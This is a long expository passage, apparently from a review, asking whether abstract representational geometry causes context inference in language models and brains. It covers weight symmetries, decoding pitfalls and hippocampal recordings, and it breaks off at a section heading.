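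A hypothetical attention head could perform this task by scoring each earlier trial, adding 6 if the word matches the current one and 2*cc*′ for context, where *c* and *c*′ are the context coordinates of the current and earlier trials. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. If all words and contexts have appeared equally often, about 97 percent of the weight goes to trials with the same word in the same context, and the head can copy their response. Without the context term, the head would give equal weight to the word's trials under both rules, and its output would not indicate which response to give. The exponential supplies the nonlinear step that the task requires. The head's parameters were fixed before the session's words were drawn, so it can handle all four words only if context lies along a direction those parameters already pick out.

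Under this reply, geometry does not cause any individual answer. Some part of the network must also read the geometry, or else it explains only what an analyst's decoder can do. Parallel directions are unnecessary if that reader has been able to adapt to every condition. For example, in the "separate codes" column of the earlier table of coordinates, a stage that adds the second and third coordinates outputs a value of 0 in context 1 and a value of 2 in context 2 for both stimuli.

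The monkeys had encountered every combination many times, so their brains could have learned a readout of that sort. A language model with frozen weights and new words each session could not, so a shared direction would explain more in its case. But the direction would have to stay the same from session to session, or at least remain readable by the same weights. Zeng and Wang measure the geometry separately in each session, which doesn't test this.

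One could instead resist the third premise by choosing a different effect. Geometry might affect how *often* a network infers across many trials, even if it causes no single answer. Interventionism allows this in principle, but a score is a poor target for intervention because the effect of raising it depends on how it is raised. Raising total cholesterol, for example, affects heart disease differently depending on which type of cholesterol goes up. Parallelism can likewise go up in ways that don't help transfer. In the tilted example, the score was perfect but the decoder misclassified half the points.

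### Readable but unused

Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that plays the causal role, from its content, which is what the state stands for. Decoding context from a state doesn't show that the state stands for context, or that the network uses it. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose criticism Williams and colleagues recount, made this point against studies that had decoded the truth of statements from language models and called the result belief. They argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content.

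The word-by-word learner shows that decoding can be misleading, because a decoder can identify the context perfectly even though the learner has no context variable. Suppose the learner stores +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", in the order "baf", "teq", "zir", "dru". Its memory is (+1, +1, −1, −1) in context 1 and (−1, −1, +1, +1) in context 2. A decoder with weights (+1, +1, −1, −1) gives 4 in context 1 and −4 in context 2, so the sign of its output identifies the context.

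The difference between a word-by-word learner and one that infers the context appears only just after a switch. After the word-by-word learner corrects "baf", the decoder's output is 2, which still indicates context 1. The output falls to 0 after the learner corrects "teq" and to −2 after it corrects "zir". For a learner that infers the context, the output would go from 4 to −4 in one step. Most trials in a block come after these few, so block averages barely distinguish the two learners.

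Something like this may explain one of Zeng and Wang's results. Just before each word appears, a decoder identifies the context with about 90 percent accuracy in sessions where the models do not reliably infer, compared with 93 percent in sessions where they do. The models in both groups had learned the rule by the end of each block, so we would expect some decodable trace.

Information can also be decodable without affecting anything downstream. Each stage of a network multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, and if that matrix sends the context direction to zero, nothing the stage computes depends on context. An attention head that reads 4,096 numbers through a matrix with 128 rows discards at least 3,968 dimensions, though other components may use them. Unlike the network's own stages, a decoder is fitted using the correct labels and can search the whole space for a direction that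 works, so it can find information that those stages don't use.

### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention settles whether a direction matters only if it doesn't change other candidate causes at the same time. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it does. One example is iterative null space projection, which fits a decoder, deletes its direction, and repeats this until no linear decoder succeeds. Williams and colleagues report the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish the hypothesized content from a confounding one. In the reversal task, deleting everything that decodes context would also delete a record of the four associations, since the two agree on most trials. If the answers then got worse, either loss could be the reason.

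Adding activity has the same weakness. An analyst's estimate of the context direction may tilt slightly towards the response "right", and adding enough activity along it would then make the model output "right" for that reason alone. The task makes this error detectable, because a real change of context switches two of the words from left to right and the other two from right to left, and a bias towards one response can't do both. Fine-tuning, which Zeng and Wang use, is harder to check this way because it alters weights that affect many variables at once.

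### The evidence each claim needs

Claims about a context direction come in four grades, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is present | A decoder transfers to stimuli and blocks left out of its fitting, and does better than on randomly arranged data | Transfer disappears when training and test trials come from different blocks |
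| The network uses it | Removing the normal variation along the direction spoils answers after a switch, and removing as much variation along other directions does not | Answers stay the same, and no backup route accounts for it |
| It is sufficient to change behaviour | Moving the coordinate to its usual value for the other context reverses the answers to all four words, including words that played no part in finding the direction | Every answer drifts towards the same response, or only unnaturally large changes work |
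| Identified parts explain it | One component writes the coordinate after an error, another reads it and combines it with the word, and cutting the link between them stops inference as predicted | Inference survives the cut |

Intervening on a direction may not show whether the network uses it. A network with a backup route may still answer correctly after an experimenter removes a direction it normally relies on. A push along a direction can also change the output through a path that the network never uses on its own. Tracing the components that write and read the code can resolve both cases. It also makes the role of the arrangement itself testable, because researchers who know the reader's weights can use the cosine formula to predict how far the context directions could diverge before the reader failed, and on which words it would fail.

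## When geometry and function come apart

A later stage reads context by computing *w*·*v*, where *v* is the context direction and *w* is the stage's weights. In some parts of a network, *v* and *w* can change together so that the angles between activation vectors change but every output stays the same, in which case those angles explain nothing about the outputs.

### Angles that the weights can undo

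An attention head multiplies each incoming activation vector by a value matrix, takes a weighted sum of the results across text positions, and multiplies that sum by an output matrix. Multiplying the value vectors by any invertible matrix *M* and building its inverse into the output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged, because applying *M* before or after the weighted sum gives the same result. Similarly, multiplying the query vectors by *M* and the key vectors by the inverse of its transpose preserves their dot products, which set the attention weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a review, describes both symmetries.

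Dropping the empty third coordinate from the reusable code in the first table of coordinates gives a two-dimensional example. Let *M* send (*p*, *q*) to (*p* + *q*, *q*). The new output matrix undoes this by subtracting the second coordinate from the first.

| Condition | Original value vector | Transformed value vector | Output, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, context 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
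| A, context 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| B, context 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B, context 2 | (3, 2) | (5, 2) | (3, 2) |

The context direction changes from (0, 2) to (2, 2) for both stimuli, so the two context directions are still exactly parallel. Their angle with the stimulus direction, (3, 0), drops from 90 degrees to 45. As in the earlier tilted example, a decoder fitted on A alone now misclassifies one of the two B conditions, even though nothing outside the head has changed.

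A linear map preserves exact parallelism, because it sends equal vectors to equal vectors, but it can change partial parallelism. In the earlier tetrahedron, shrinking the axis that carries the combination of context and stimulus to a tenth of its length raises the cosine between the context directions from 0 to 0.98, and stretching it threefold lowers the cosine to −0.8. The output weights can undo either change, leaving the head's output the same. A fairly high parallelism score inside a head could therefore be an accident of which of these equivalent sets of weights training produced.

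Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general rule. If rewriting a network's weights changes a quantity but not the function, that quantity is a property of the chosen weights and not of the model. Under any invertible map, constant offsets stay constant and subspaces keep their dimensions, but lengths and angles can change. The reading *w*·*v* also stays the same. If the activity is multiplied by *M*, the reading weights are multiplied by the inverse transpose of *M*, which preserves the product even though |*w*|, |*v*| and the angle between them can all change.

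Trained networks do differ in ways like these. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used a wide set of symmetries to line up the weights of independently trained GPT-2 models. They could then move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's with little or no rise in error. Reordering the neurons alone, as most earlier work did, often leaves a region of higher error along that line.

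Current architectures restrict some of this freedom. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, so *M* cancels only if it commutes with those rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that this shrinks the symmetry for queries and keys but leaves the one for values intact. The remaining query-key symmetries can stretch some planes more than others, as Yao and colleagues point out, so angles between queries remain arbitrary. Feed-forward blocks also have a little freedom. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that in the type Llama models use, one can scale up a hidden unit's linear input and scale down its output weights to match, which also changes the angles between hidden vectors.

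### Why the residual stream is different

A normalization layer rescales the residual stream vector before each block reads it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square length. Rotating the whole stream does not change that length, so the surrounding weights can undo the rotation exactly, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses this result to compress models. The shear in the table would change the length by a different factor for each vector, and no fixed matrix can undo that. The weights can therefore undo essentially only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, all of which preserve angles.

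*KroQuant* (2026) checked the rotation result on 32 random vectors of 64 numbers each. Rotating before RMSNorm and rotating back afterwards changed no entry by more than about two millionths. With LayerNorm, an older scheme that also subtracts the vector's mean, the largest change was 0.92. But *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to rewrite a LayerNorm network in RMSNorm form by moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights.

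Where one measures still matters. RMSNorm layers usually divide by the length and then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. One could move those scales into the next weight matrix without changing the function, so angles measured just after the scaling are arbitrary again. A context direction found in the residual stream itself is better evidence than one found inside a head, because angles in the stream are not arbitrary in this way.

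Exact symmetries also set only a lower bound on how much a network's hidden geometry can vary without changing its function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of solutions for a network with two linear layers, *y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Many pairs of matrices solve a given task perfectly, and the hidden vectors *W*₁*x* can take almost any arrangement. In one demonstration, the network correctly placed items in a hierarchy while its hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant.

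### What noise and further learning add

The argument so far assumes exact arithmetic and finished training. Without those assumptions, there are good reasons to prefer right angles, even where a trained readout could work without them.

Suppose a network writes two variables along unit vectors at an angle *θ*. Weights that read the first variable without picking up the second must be at right angles to the second vector, and they need a length of 1/sin *θ* to recover the full signal. They amplify noise in the activity by the same factor, which is 1 at 90 degrees, 1.4 at 45 and 5.8 at 10.

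A simpler readout, with weights along the first direction, also picks up a fraction cos *θ* of the second variable, or 71 percent at 45 degrees. This overlap interferes with learning, because strengthening a readout's response to one variable by adding weight along that variable's direction changes its response to the other by 71 percent as much at that angle. A readout trained on a single stimulus can't correct for the overlap, which is why transfer failed in the tilted example.

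Braun and colleagues show that noise in the input doesn't favour any hidden arrangement, because it reaches the output through the product *W*₂*W*₁, which is the same for all of them. For a similar reason, low error on new data can't distinguish between them. Noise in the weights does constrain the geometry, and their simulations suggest that this also holds in nonlinear networks.

The sheared head shows why. Suppose two inputs vary independently with equal strength, and the network copies them. With *W*₁ and *W*₂ both equal to the identity, the squared entries of the two matrices sum to 2 each. With *W*₁ = *M* and *W*₂ = *M*⁻¹, they sum to 3 each. Small random errors in the weights produce squared output error in proportion to these sums, so the sheared version has 50 percent more. This matters for a brain whose synapses fluctuate. It matters far less for a language model with frozen weights,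 though a similar effect may have shaped the model during training.

### Equal performance, unequal geometry

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested how closely representation follows function by training a four-layer network on two equally important tasks. The network took 32 binary inputs. One output gave the value of a single input, which is easy to learn, and another gave whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard. The network performed both tasks perfectly on inputs it had not trained on.

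*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for around 5 percent. The first two principal components separated the inputs only by the easy feature. When the experimenters kept just those two components, the network classified the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to exceed chance.

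Both codes were functional. Adding enough of a feature's difference vector flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing any answer about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller push because its two values lay closer together. Ranking directions by variance would have put the hard feature's direction near the bottom, even though the network used it.

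Lampinen and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. One is that networks learn the easy feature first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other is that networks can build an odd-or-even judgement from intermediate steps in several ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. But some networks trained with dropout, which randomly silences units, slightly favoured the hard feature, and one type of image network gave more variance to shape than to colour even though it learned colour faster.

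In the reversal task, context may well be a harder feature than word identity, because it depends on comparing earlier trials, while a word's identity is available from the word itself. A context code could drive the answers and still fall mostly in the 5 percent of the variance that Zeng and Wang usually discard. A low score would then not mean that context was absent.

The 2025 paper adds an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is present, but in a form designed to prevent simple decoding. So systematic computation doesn't require a readable geometry in principle. The example provides little evidence about what trained networks do. The paper notes that such encryption is too slow for many uses, which may hint at why learned systems end up with simpler formats.

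*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with practically the same output. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it over all pixels draws a picture of a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. The second has the same architecture but was trained by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture.

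A network's outputs across all possible inputs form a single picture, so one can also draw what each hidden unit computes. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network and persists, but in the trained network it doesn't appear until the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing single weights in the bred network opened the mouth or closed an eye, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

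Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network could have the same organization as the bred one, but in a rotated set of axes. They plotted principal components instead of units and changed weights along random directions, and the trained network still looked disordered. However, their evidence comes from a few pictures, and their extension to language models is largely an analogy. Breeding also altered the weights in each generation, and people kept the offspring that still looked good. This process resembles the weight noise in Braun and colleagues' theory and may explain much of the bred network's order.

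### A geometry that forms but does little

The skull networks differ in how they respond to changes in their weights. A different problem is whether a language model can use a geometry it builds from its prompt while its weights stay the same. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid or line and gave four open-weight models (4 to 27 billion parameters) a long sequence of moves between neighbouring words. As the sequence grew, the distances between the words' activation vectors came to match their distances on the grid or line, replicating an earlier finding.

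In the first test, the models had to give a valid next word. They did well when the sequence was in their own partly written reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The geometry was as good in the second case as in the first, or slightly better. Success in the first case may not have depended on the geometry, since a model could copy a word that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

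In the second test, the models saw the sequence, then examples of a rule such as "go two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid they scored about 40 percent, which is weak evidence that they used the grid, because guessing could have scored 33 percent. The prompt contained six of the eight possible examples, which used up 12 of the 16 words and left only three possible answers besides the new word itself. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 percent, so they could learn the rule.

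Lepori and colleagues conclude that the geometry is largely "inert", but their follow-up suggests a narrower reading. The words' vectors matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the original sequence. The models may therefore have failed because the geometry didn't carry over to the examples, rather than because they failed to use a good geometry that was present. Only an intervention could distinguish these explanations, and the study didn't include one. The study also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, which write out intermediate steps. Some handled lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Newer models may do better.

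For the reversal task, context should be measured where the model computes its answer, because a clean geometry on the words of earlier trials would be weak evidence about the current trial.

### Why training produces abstract geometry

If networks can do without abstract geometry, one has to explain why it appears so often. One answer is that the tasks a network learns leave their own structure in its hidden layer. Among the solutions of a two-layer linear network, those with the smallest hidden activity and readout weights have a geometry that, up to rotation, depends only on the training data. Braun and colleagues give the formula. Suppose there are four conditions, two contexts by two stimuli, and each has its own input unit. The formula then gives these cosines between the two context directions:

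| What the outputs must report | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Context and stimulus | 1 |
| Context 25 times, stimulus 25 times, their combination once | 0.67 |
| Context, stimulus and their combination, once each | 0 |
| Their combination alone | −1 |

When many tasks depend on context alone, the direction that encodes context becomes reusable, while tasks that depend on the combination of context and stimulus make it less so. In the reversal task, this combination determines the correct response, so the task alone gives no reason to expect an abstract context code in the layer just before the response. The pressure to form one has to come from earlier steps of the computation or from other tasks that use context.

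Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found the corresponding effect in nonlinear networks. Training on several tasks over the same underlying variables produced abstract codes, which helped the networks learn new tasks from few examples. The learned geometry also depends on the type of nonlinearity. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, report that representations in networks with tanh units tend to reflect the structure of the outputs, while those in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, keep more of the structure of the inputs.

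Tasks also shape geometry because of noise. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) prove that the best code for telling categories apart spreads activity out near the boundaries between them, where noise does the most harm, and compresses it elsewhere. Their theory measures the distance between two states relative to the noise, which gives distance a natural unit. Applying the same invertible map to the signal and the noise leaves this distance unchanged, so the measure avoids the arbitrariness of angles inside an attention head.

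None of this shows whether abstract geometry causes generalization. Training on many tasks could produce the geometry, which then makes generalization possible, or it could produce a shared computation of context that leads to both. The change of basis does rule out one version of the causal claim, that the network's existing generalizations require right angles. If we shear the value vectors of a trained head and correct the output weights to compensate, all of those generalizations are preserved exactly. They depend on a match between the representation and the weights that read it.

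However, a new readout trained on the sheared vectors from few examples would generalize worse. Lampinen and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained new classifiers on their network's hidden layer. The easy and hard features predicted the new label equally well, but when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Geometry can thus influence generalization during training, while later layers are still adapting to earlier ones, but have no separate effect once the weights match.

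A language model doing the reversal task is no longer updating its weights. Orthogonal representations could still keep a session's new words from interfering with the model's processing of context, but in a space with so many dimensions, even random directions are usually nearly orthogonal.

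## Evidence from recordings and perturbations of the brain

The brain's connections keep changing during the reversal task, so its representational geometry may also change as a person learns to infer the context. If abstract geometry supports inference, the two should appear together. Two studies looked for this link by recording brain activity, one in monkeys that had mastered the task and the other in people who had never seen it.

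### Monkeys with long practice

Bernardi and colleagues trained two male rhesus monkeys until their performance was stable, then began recording. The context switched every 50 to 70 trials. The recorded neurons included 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Earlier work had found rule-encoding neurons in both frontal areas.

The first analysis used a 900-millisecond window that ended just before the new image could affect the neurons. Activity in that window can reflect only the context and what happened on earlier trials. All three areas represented context and the previous trial's reward abstractly. The two frontal areas also represented the previous action abstractly. The hippocampus did not, although a decoder could read the previous action from its activity.

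This changed once the image appeared. A decoder could still read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but the decoder no longer transferred to conditions left out of its training. Context was only weakly abstract in the anterior cingulate cortex but stayed abstract in the hippocampus. The nonlinear mixing that a decision requires could have disrupted the parallel directions in the frontal areas.

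The hippocampus probably doesn't make the decision, because information about the coming action and the expected reward rose more slowly there than in the frontal areas. An abstract context code could still contribute to the decision, since the frontal areas have one just before the image appears. The interval in which the decision forms was too short to analyse separately, so the recordings don't show whether the code contributes.

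Bernardi and colleagues also compared error trials with correct trials, using activity recorded before the image appeared. They fitted context decoders to correct trials and tested them on other correct trials and on error trials. The table gives the drop in decoding accuracy on error trials, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Area | Drop in CCGP | Drop in ordinary decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
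| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The drops in CCGP are statistically significant and the drops in ordinary decoding are not. The paper concludes that the geometry of context, rather than its mere presence, relates to performance. But in the two frontal areas the two measures drop by almost the same amount, and the decoding estimates are three times as noisy, so the difference in significance doesn't show that the drops themselves differ.

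The drops are also small. If a monkey erred because it had the wrong context in mind, the decoder should usually output that context. Suppose the decoder identifies the actual context on 80 percent of trials when the monkey has it right, and on 20 percent when the monkey has it wrong. A drop of 0.107 would then mean that a mistaken context caused about 18 percent of the errors.

All of these errors came more than five trials after a switch, and the other analyses also excluded the start of each block. By that point the monkeys had usually seen most of the images under the new rule. Bernardi and colleagues therefore measured the geometry once the context was settled, not during the few trials on which the monkeys inferred a new one.

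### People new to the task

Courellis and colleagues recorded neurons in epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Courellis's doctoral dissertation, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), describes the experiment in full. Seventeen patients completed 42 sessions, each with four new pictures (a person, a macaque, a fruit and a car). Courellis dropped six sessions in which the patient performed at chance even on pictures already seen since the switch. The other 36 yielded 2,694 neurons in six brain areas, 494 of them in the hippocampus.

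In the inference-absent sessions, patients still answered accurately by the end of each block. They had learned the associations in both contexts, but after an error on one picture they did not update their answers for the others. The comparison with inference-present sessions is a good one because patients knew the answers in both kinds of session.

The main analysis counted spikes from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds after the picture appeared. Patients took 1.08 seconds on average to respond, and about three quarters of the spikes came before the response. In inference-absent sessions, neither ordinary decoding of context from the hippocampus (p = 0.12) nor CCGP (p = 0.51) was above chance. In inference-present sessions, both were above chance (p = 0.00005 and p = 0.02), as was the parallelism score.

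A second variable, the "stimulus pair", became abstract in the hippocampus at the same time. It groups pictures that share a correct response, and the groups stay the same after the switch because all four responses reverse together. Shattering dimensionality also rose, from 0.57 to 0.62, so the code became more flexible as well as more abstract.

This could mean that the hippocampus lacked information about context when patients didn't infer, so Courellis repeated the analysis with two pictures at a time. Context could now be decoded for many pairs in both kinds of session, with average accuracies of 63 percent without inference and 67 percent with it. Four unrelated patterns are easier to split into two groups than eight, which may be why context showed up here and not in the main analysis. But a context decoder trained on one picture worked on another only in the sessions with inference,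 where the context directions for different pictures had become more parallel.

This is the best evidence in either study that the format of the code matters, not only its content. But it isn't conclusive. The difference between 63 and 67 percent has a p-value of 0.065, so the code may also have contained somewhat more information when inference occurred.

The responses of single neurons partly explain this. Courellis scored each picture-selective neuron from 0 to 4 for how consistently a change of context raised or lowered its firing across the four pictures. In the hippocampus, the average score rose from 1.8 to 2.9. The centroids of the two contexts also moved apart, although the average distance between groups of conditions shrank.

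The other areas behaved differently after the picture appeared:

| Area | Neurons | What was abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 494 | Context and stimulus pair, only with inference |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 463 | Stimulus pair, only with inference |
| Pre-supplementary motor area | 269 | Response, clearly only with inference |
| Amygdala | 889 | Stimulus pair, weakly, with or without inference |
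| Ventral temporal cortex | 269 | Groupings of the pictures, with or without inference |
| Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex | 310 | Neither context nor any other task variable |

Picture identity affected 73 percent of neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area, and 22 percent in the hippocampus. Yet the visual area's code for the pictures did not reorganize when patients made inferences, so the change in the hippocampus doesn't look like a general improvement in the recordings or in the patients' attention to the pictures.

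In the second before the picture appeared, the hippocampus represented context abstractly, again only in inference-present sessions. In those sessions, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex also represented context during this period. So the patients' brains seem to have maintained the context between trials, as the monkeys' did.

The hippocampus had an abstract code for context in both species, but the species differed in other ways. Before the image appeared, all three areas recorded in monkeys had an abstract code for context, which Courellis attributes to the monkeys' long training. After the image appeared, the monkey hippocampus had an abstract code for the response, while the human hippocampus had one for the stimulus pair. A high CCGP for one of these forces the other below chance, so the two hippocampi represented the same eight conditions with incompatible geometries.

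### Controls and error trials

Firing rates in the hippocampus were 60 percent lower in inference-present sessions, and this difference alone could distort measures of distance. A few sessions with very high rates caused much of the gap, which fell to 32 percent when they were excluded. The geometric results held without those sessions, and they also held in a further control that matched the distribution of firing rates between the two groups.

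Courellis also removed every neuron whose average firing depended on context, response or reward, and context remained abstract in the remaining neurons. The code is therefore spread across many neurons with mixed responses. The results did not change when tissue where seizures began was left out, or when only sessions with similar accuracy on the ordinary, non-inference trials were compared.

On error trials in inference-present sessions, context was harder to decode, and its parallelism score no longer exceeded chance. The same was true in the second before the picture appeared, so the context code was already weak before a wrong answer. Unlike the monkey study, this one found a clear loss of both information and format on errors, so the errors can't show which of the two the patients needed. The analysis also included neurons with as few as one error per condition, so the centroids are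 noisy.

Some of the p-values overstate the evidence. For the difference in context decoding between the two kinds of session, Courellis reports a value of about 10⁻²⁷ from a rank test. An exact rank test on 36 sessions couldn't give a p-value below about 10⁻¹⁰, even if the two kinds separated perfectly. The test must have treated a larger set of values as independent, presumably the 1,000 random draws of trials that went into each average. More draws would lower the p-value further without adding any patients. The comparisons with chance, such as p = 0.02 for the CCGP of context, are a better guide to the strength of the evidence.

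### What instructions changed

After the first session, the experimenter told every patient to notice which pictures "go together" because they have the same correct response and similar rewards. A second session with new pictures followed within minutes. Twelve patients performed well enough in both sessions for a comparison.

| Patients | Context in the hippocampus, first session | Context in the hippocampus, second session |
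|---|---|---|
| Five who inferred only after the instructions | Not decodable | Decodable, and CCGP just above chance (p = 0.047) |
| Four who never inferred | Not decodable | Not decodable |
| Three who inferred in both sessions | Decodable, high parallelism, CCGP at chance | Not reliably decodable, high parallelism, CCGP at chance |

The first two rows are the most persuasive part of the study. All nine patients heard the same words, but an abstract context code appeared only in those who used them. The five who changed serve as their own controls, which rules out fixed differences between people as an explanation. However, their result comes from 75 hippocampal neurons in the first session and 93 in the second.

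The third row fits less well. These patients made inferences throughout, yet their CCGP, the measure that defines an abstract code in this study, never exceeded chance. Courellis attributes this to the small number of neurons and points to the parallelism score, which averages over trials and so works better with scarce data. That is plausible with three patients, but it leaves the evidence for abstract geometry in people who worked out the rule unaided depending largely on the parallelism score.

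The design doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions either, because every patient received them and had already completed one session before the second. Practice alone might have led some of the five patients to infer. In an online version of the first session, about three quarters of 49 participants inferred without further help.

### Other recordings during inference

Activity in the hippocampus tracks successful inference in other tasks too. *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* describes a test in which subjects had to link a sound to an outcome through a visual cue. Blood-oxygen signals in the human hippocampus and neuronal firing in the mouse hippocampus both differed between correct and incorrect inferences. This supports a role for the hippocampus in inference, but a difference in overall activity does not show whether coding directions are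 parallel.

Hippocampal codes can also transfer when there is no hidden rule to infer, as the position code did in the 2026 study of people chasing prey on a screen. The hippocampus may therefore commonly relate variables in an abstract format that inference can use, rather than the format being a result of inference.

*Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* cites earlier findings that codes in both regions generalize across versions of a task with different sights and actions. Courellis reports something similar for context. He used some of the conditions to align activity from two inference-present sessions, and found that the context directions matched on the remaining conditions. Alignment was necessary because different sessions sample different neurons, so the match shows that the sessions share a shape, but not that they share a direction one fixed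 readout could use.

### What these recordings leave open

No patient's brain contained the population that Courellis analysed. He pooled neurons across patients and sessions, matching trials by condition, and Bernardi and colleagues did much the same. If *v*ₐ and *v*ᵦ are the context directions for two pictures, the pooled cosine is

Σₚ (*v*ₐ,ₚ · *v*ᵦ,ₚ) / (|*v*ₐ| |*v*ᵦ|),

where *p* runs over patients. Suppose ten patients contribute vectors of equal length, and the two directions are parallel in four of them and orthogonal in the other six. The pooled cosine is 0.4, which could easily beat chance even though most of the patients have no abstract code.

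Pooling also discards fluctuations that neurons share on a single trial. Courellis shuffled each neuron's trials to remove any that remained, and notes that pooled and simultaneous recordings usually give similar decoding results. Geometry may be more sensitive than decoding to the loss of these fluctuations. If shared noise pushes many neurons along the context direction at once, a readout in the brain can't average it away, so the context code would be less reliable there than in the pooled data.

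Because the sessions were grouped by behaviour, anything else that accompanies good inference could explain the difference in geometry. Matching the groups on ordinary accuracy addresses some of these possibilities, but a patient who is more alert or more curious about the pictures might both infer better and represent context more cleanly. The direction of causation is also uncertain. An abstract context code might lead the patient to infer, or it might develop because the patient has begun to infer and now thinks about context on every trial.

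Most of the data also came from trials that required no inference. Only the first showings after the initial error required it, and a block of 15 to 32 trials has at most three of these, or 9 to 20 percent. The recordings therefore tell us more about how the hippocampus represents context in people who infer than about what it does during inference.

Both studies show that an abstract context direction is present, and Courellis shows that it accompanies inference. Testing whether the brain uses it requires experiments that change neural activity.

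### Disrupting whole regions

According to the review *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, people and rodents with hippocampal damage typically remember that A goes with B but struggle to infer that A goes with C from their shared link to B. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* used ultrasound in macaques to temporarily disrupt a circuit that includes the hippocampus, thalamus and dorsomedial frontal cortex. Disrupting each part impaired reversal learning in a different way.

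These experiments establish that the regions matter, but they don't test the geometry, because disrupting a region removes the information it carries and the format of that information together, along with everything else the region does.

The review also describes two accounts of how the hippocampus supports inference. In one, the brain stores episodes separately and links them only when a question requires it, so it needs no standing code for context. In the other, the brain integrates related episodes as it learns them. The abstract context code in the second before each picture appeared fits the integration account better, since patients didn't yet know which picture they would have to respond to. But a brain could hold such a code and still reach its answer by retrieving separate episodes.

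### Changing what the activity has to do

In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record neurons in the motor cortex and a decoder converts their activity into the movement of a cursor. As *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* points out, the decoder receives input only from the recorded neurons, and the experimenter defines the mapping completely. The experimenter therefore knows the reading weights *w* exactly, unlike in all the recordings above.

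Sadtler and colleagues (2014) tested whether the low-dimensional subspace that motor cortex activity normally occupies limits what monkeys can learn. The monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface. The researchers measured the subspace and then changed the mapping from neural activity to cursor movement. Monkeys readily learned a new mapping when they could control the cursor with activity patterns inside the subspace, but learned poorly when they needed patterns outside it.

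For example, suppose three neurons control the cursor, and the third always fires at the sum of the other two rates, so that *u*₃ = *u*₁ + *u*₂ and all activity lies in a plane. If the cursor follows *u*₁ − *u*₂, the monkey can move it either way with its usual patterns, even if it has never used them for that purpose. If the cursor instead follows *u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₃, it won't move until the monkey produces a pattern in which *u*₃ differs from *u*₁ + *u*₂.

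In Sadtler's experiment, monkeys had difficulty leaving the subspace even when doing so earned a reward, which suggests that the circuit itself limits activity to that subspace, perhaps through its connections. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, a modelling study that builds on the experiment, notes a common objection to low-dimensional findings, that activity might look low-dimensional only because most experimental tasks are simple. If so, the monkeys should have left the subspace once they were rewarded for it.

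Sadtler's experiment tests a constraint on which patterns of activity are available. It doesn't test abstract geometry, because a subspace can limit learning whether or not the directions inside it are parallel across conditions. The experiment also involved movement rather than the inference of a hidden rule.

Oby and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, applied the same method to the order of the patterns. They found the path that activity in monkeys' motor cortex naturally took over time, then challenged the animals to produce different paths, including the natural one in reverse. The monkeys couldn't do it. A reversed path passes through the same states, so a limit on the available patterns doesn't explain the failure. The failure suggests a limit set by the network's dynamics, in which the current state largely determines the next one. Like Sadtler's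 result, this is a constraint on motor cortex activity and doesn't show whether abstract coding helps with inference.

### Pushing activity along a line

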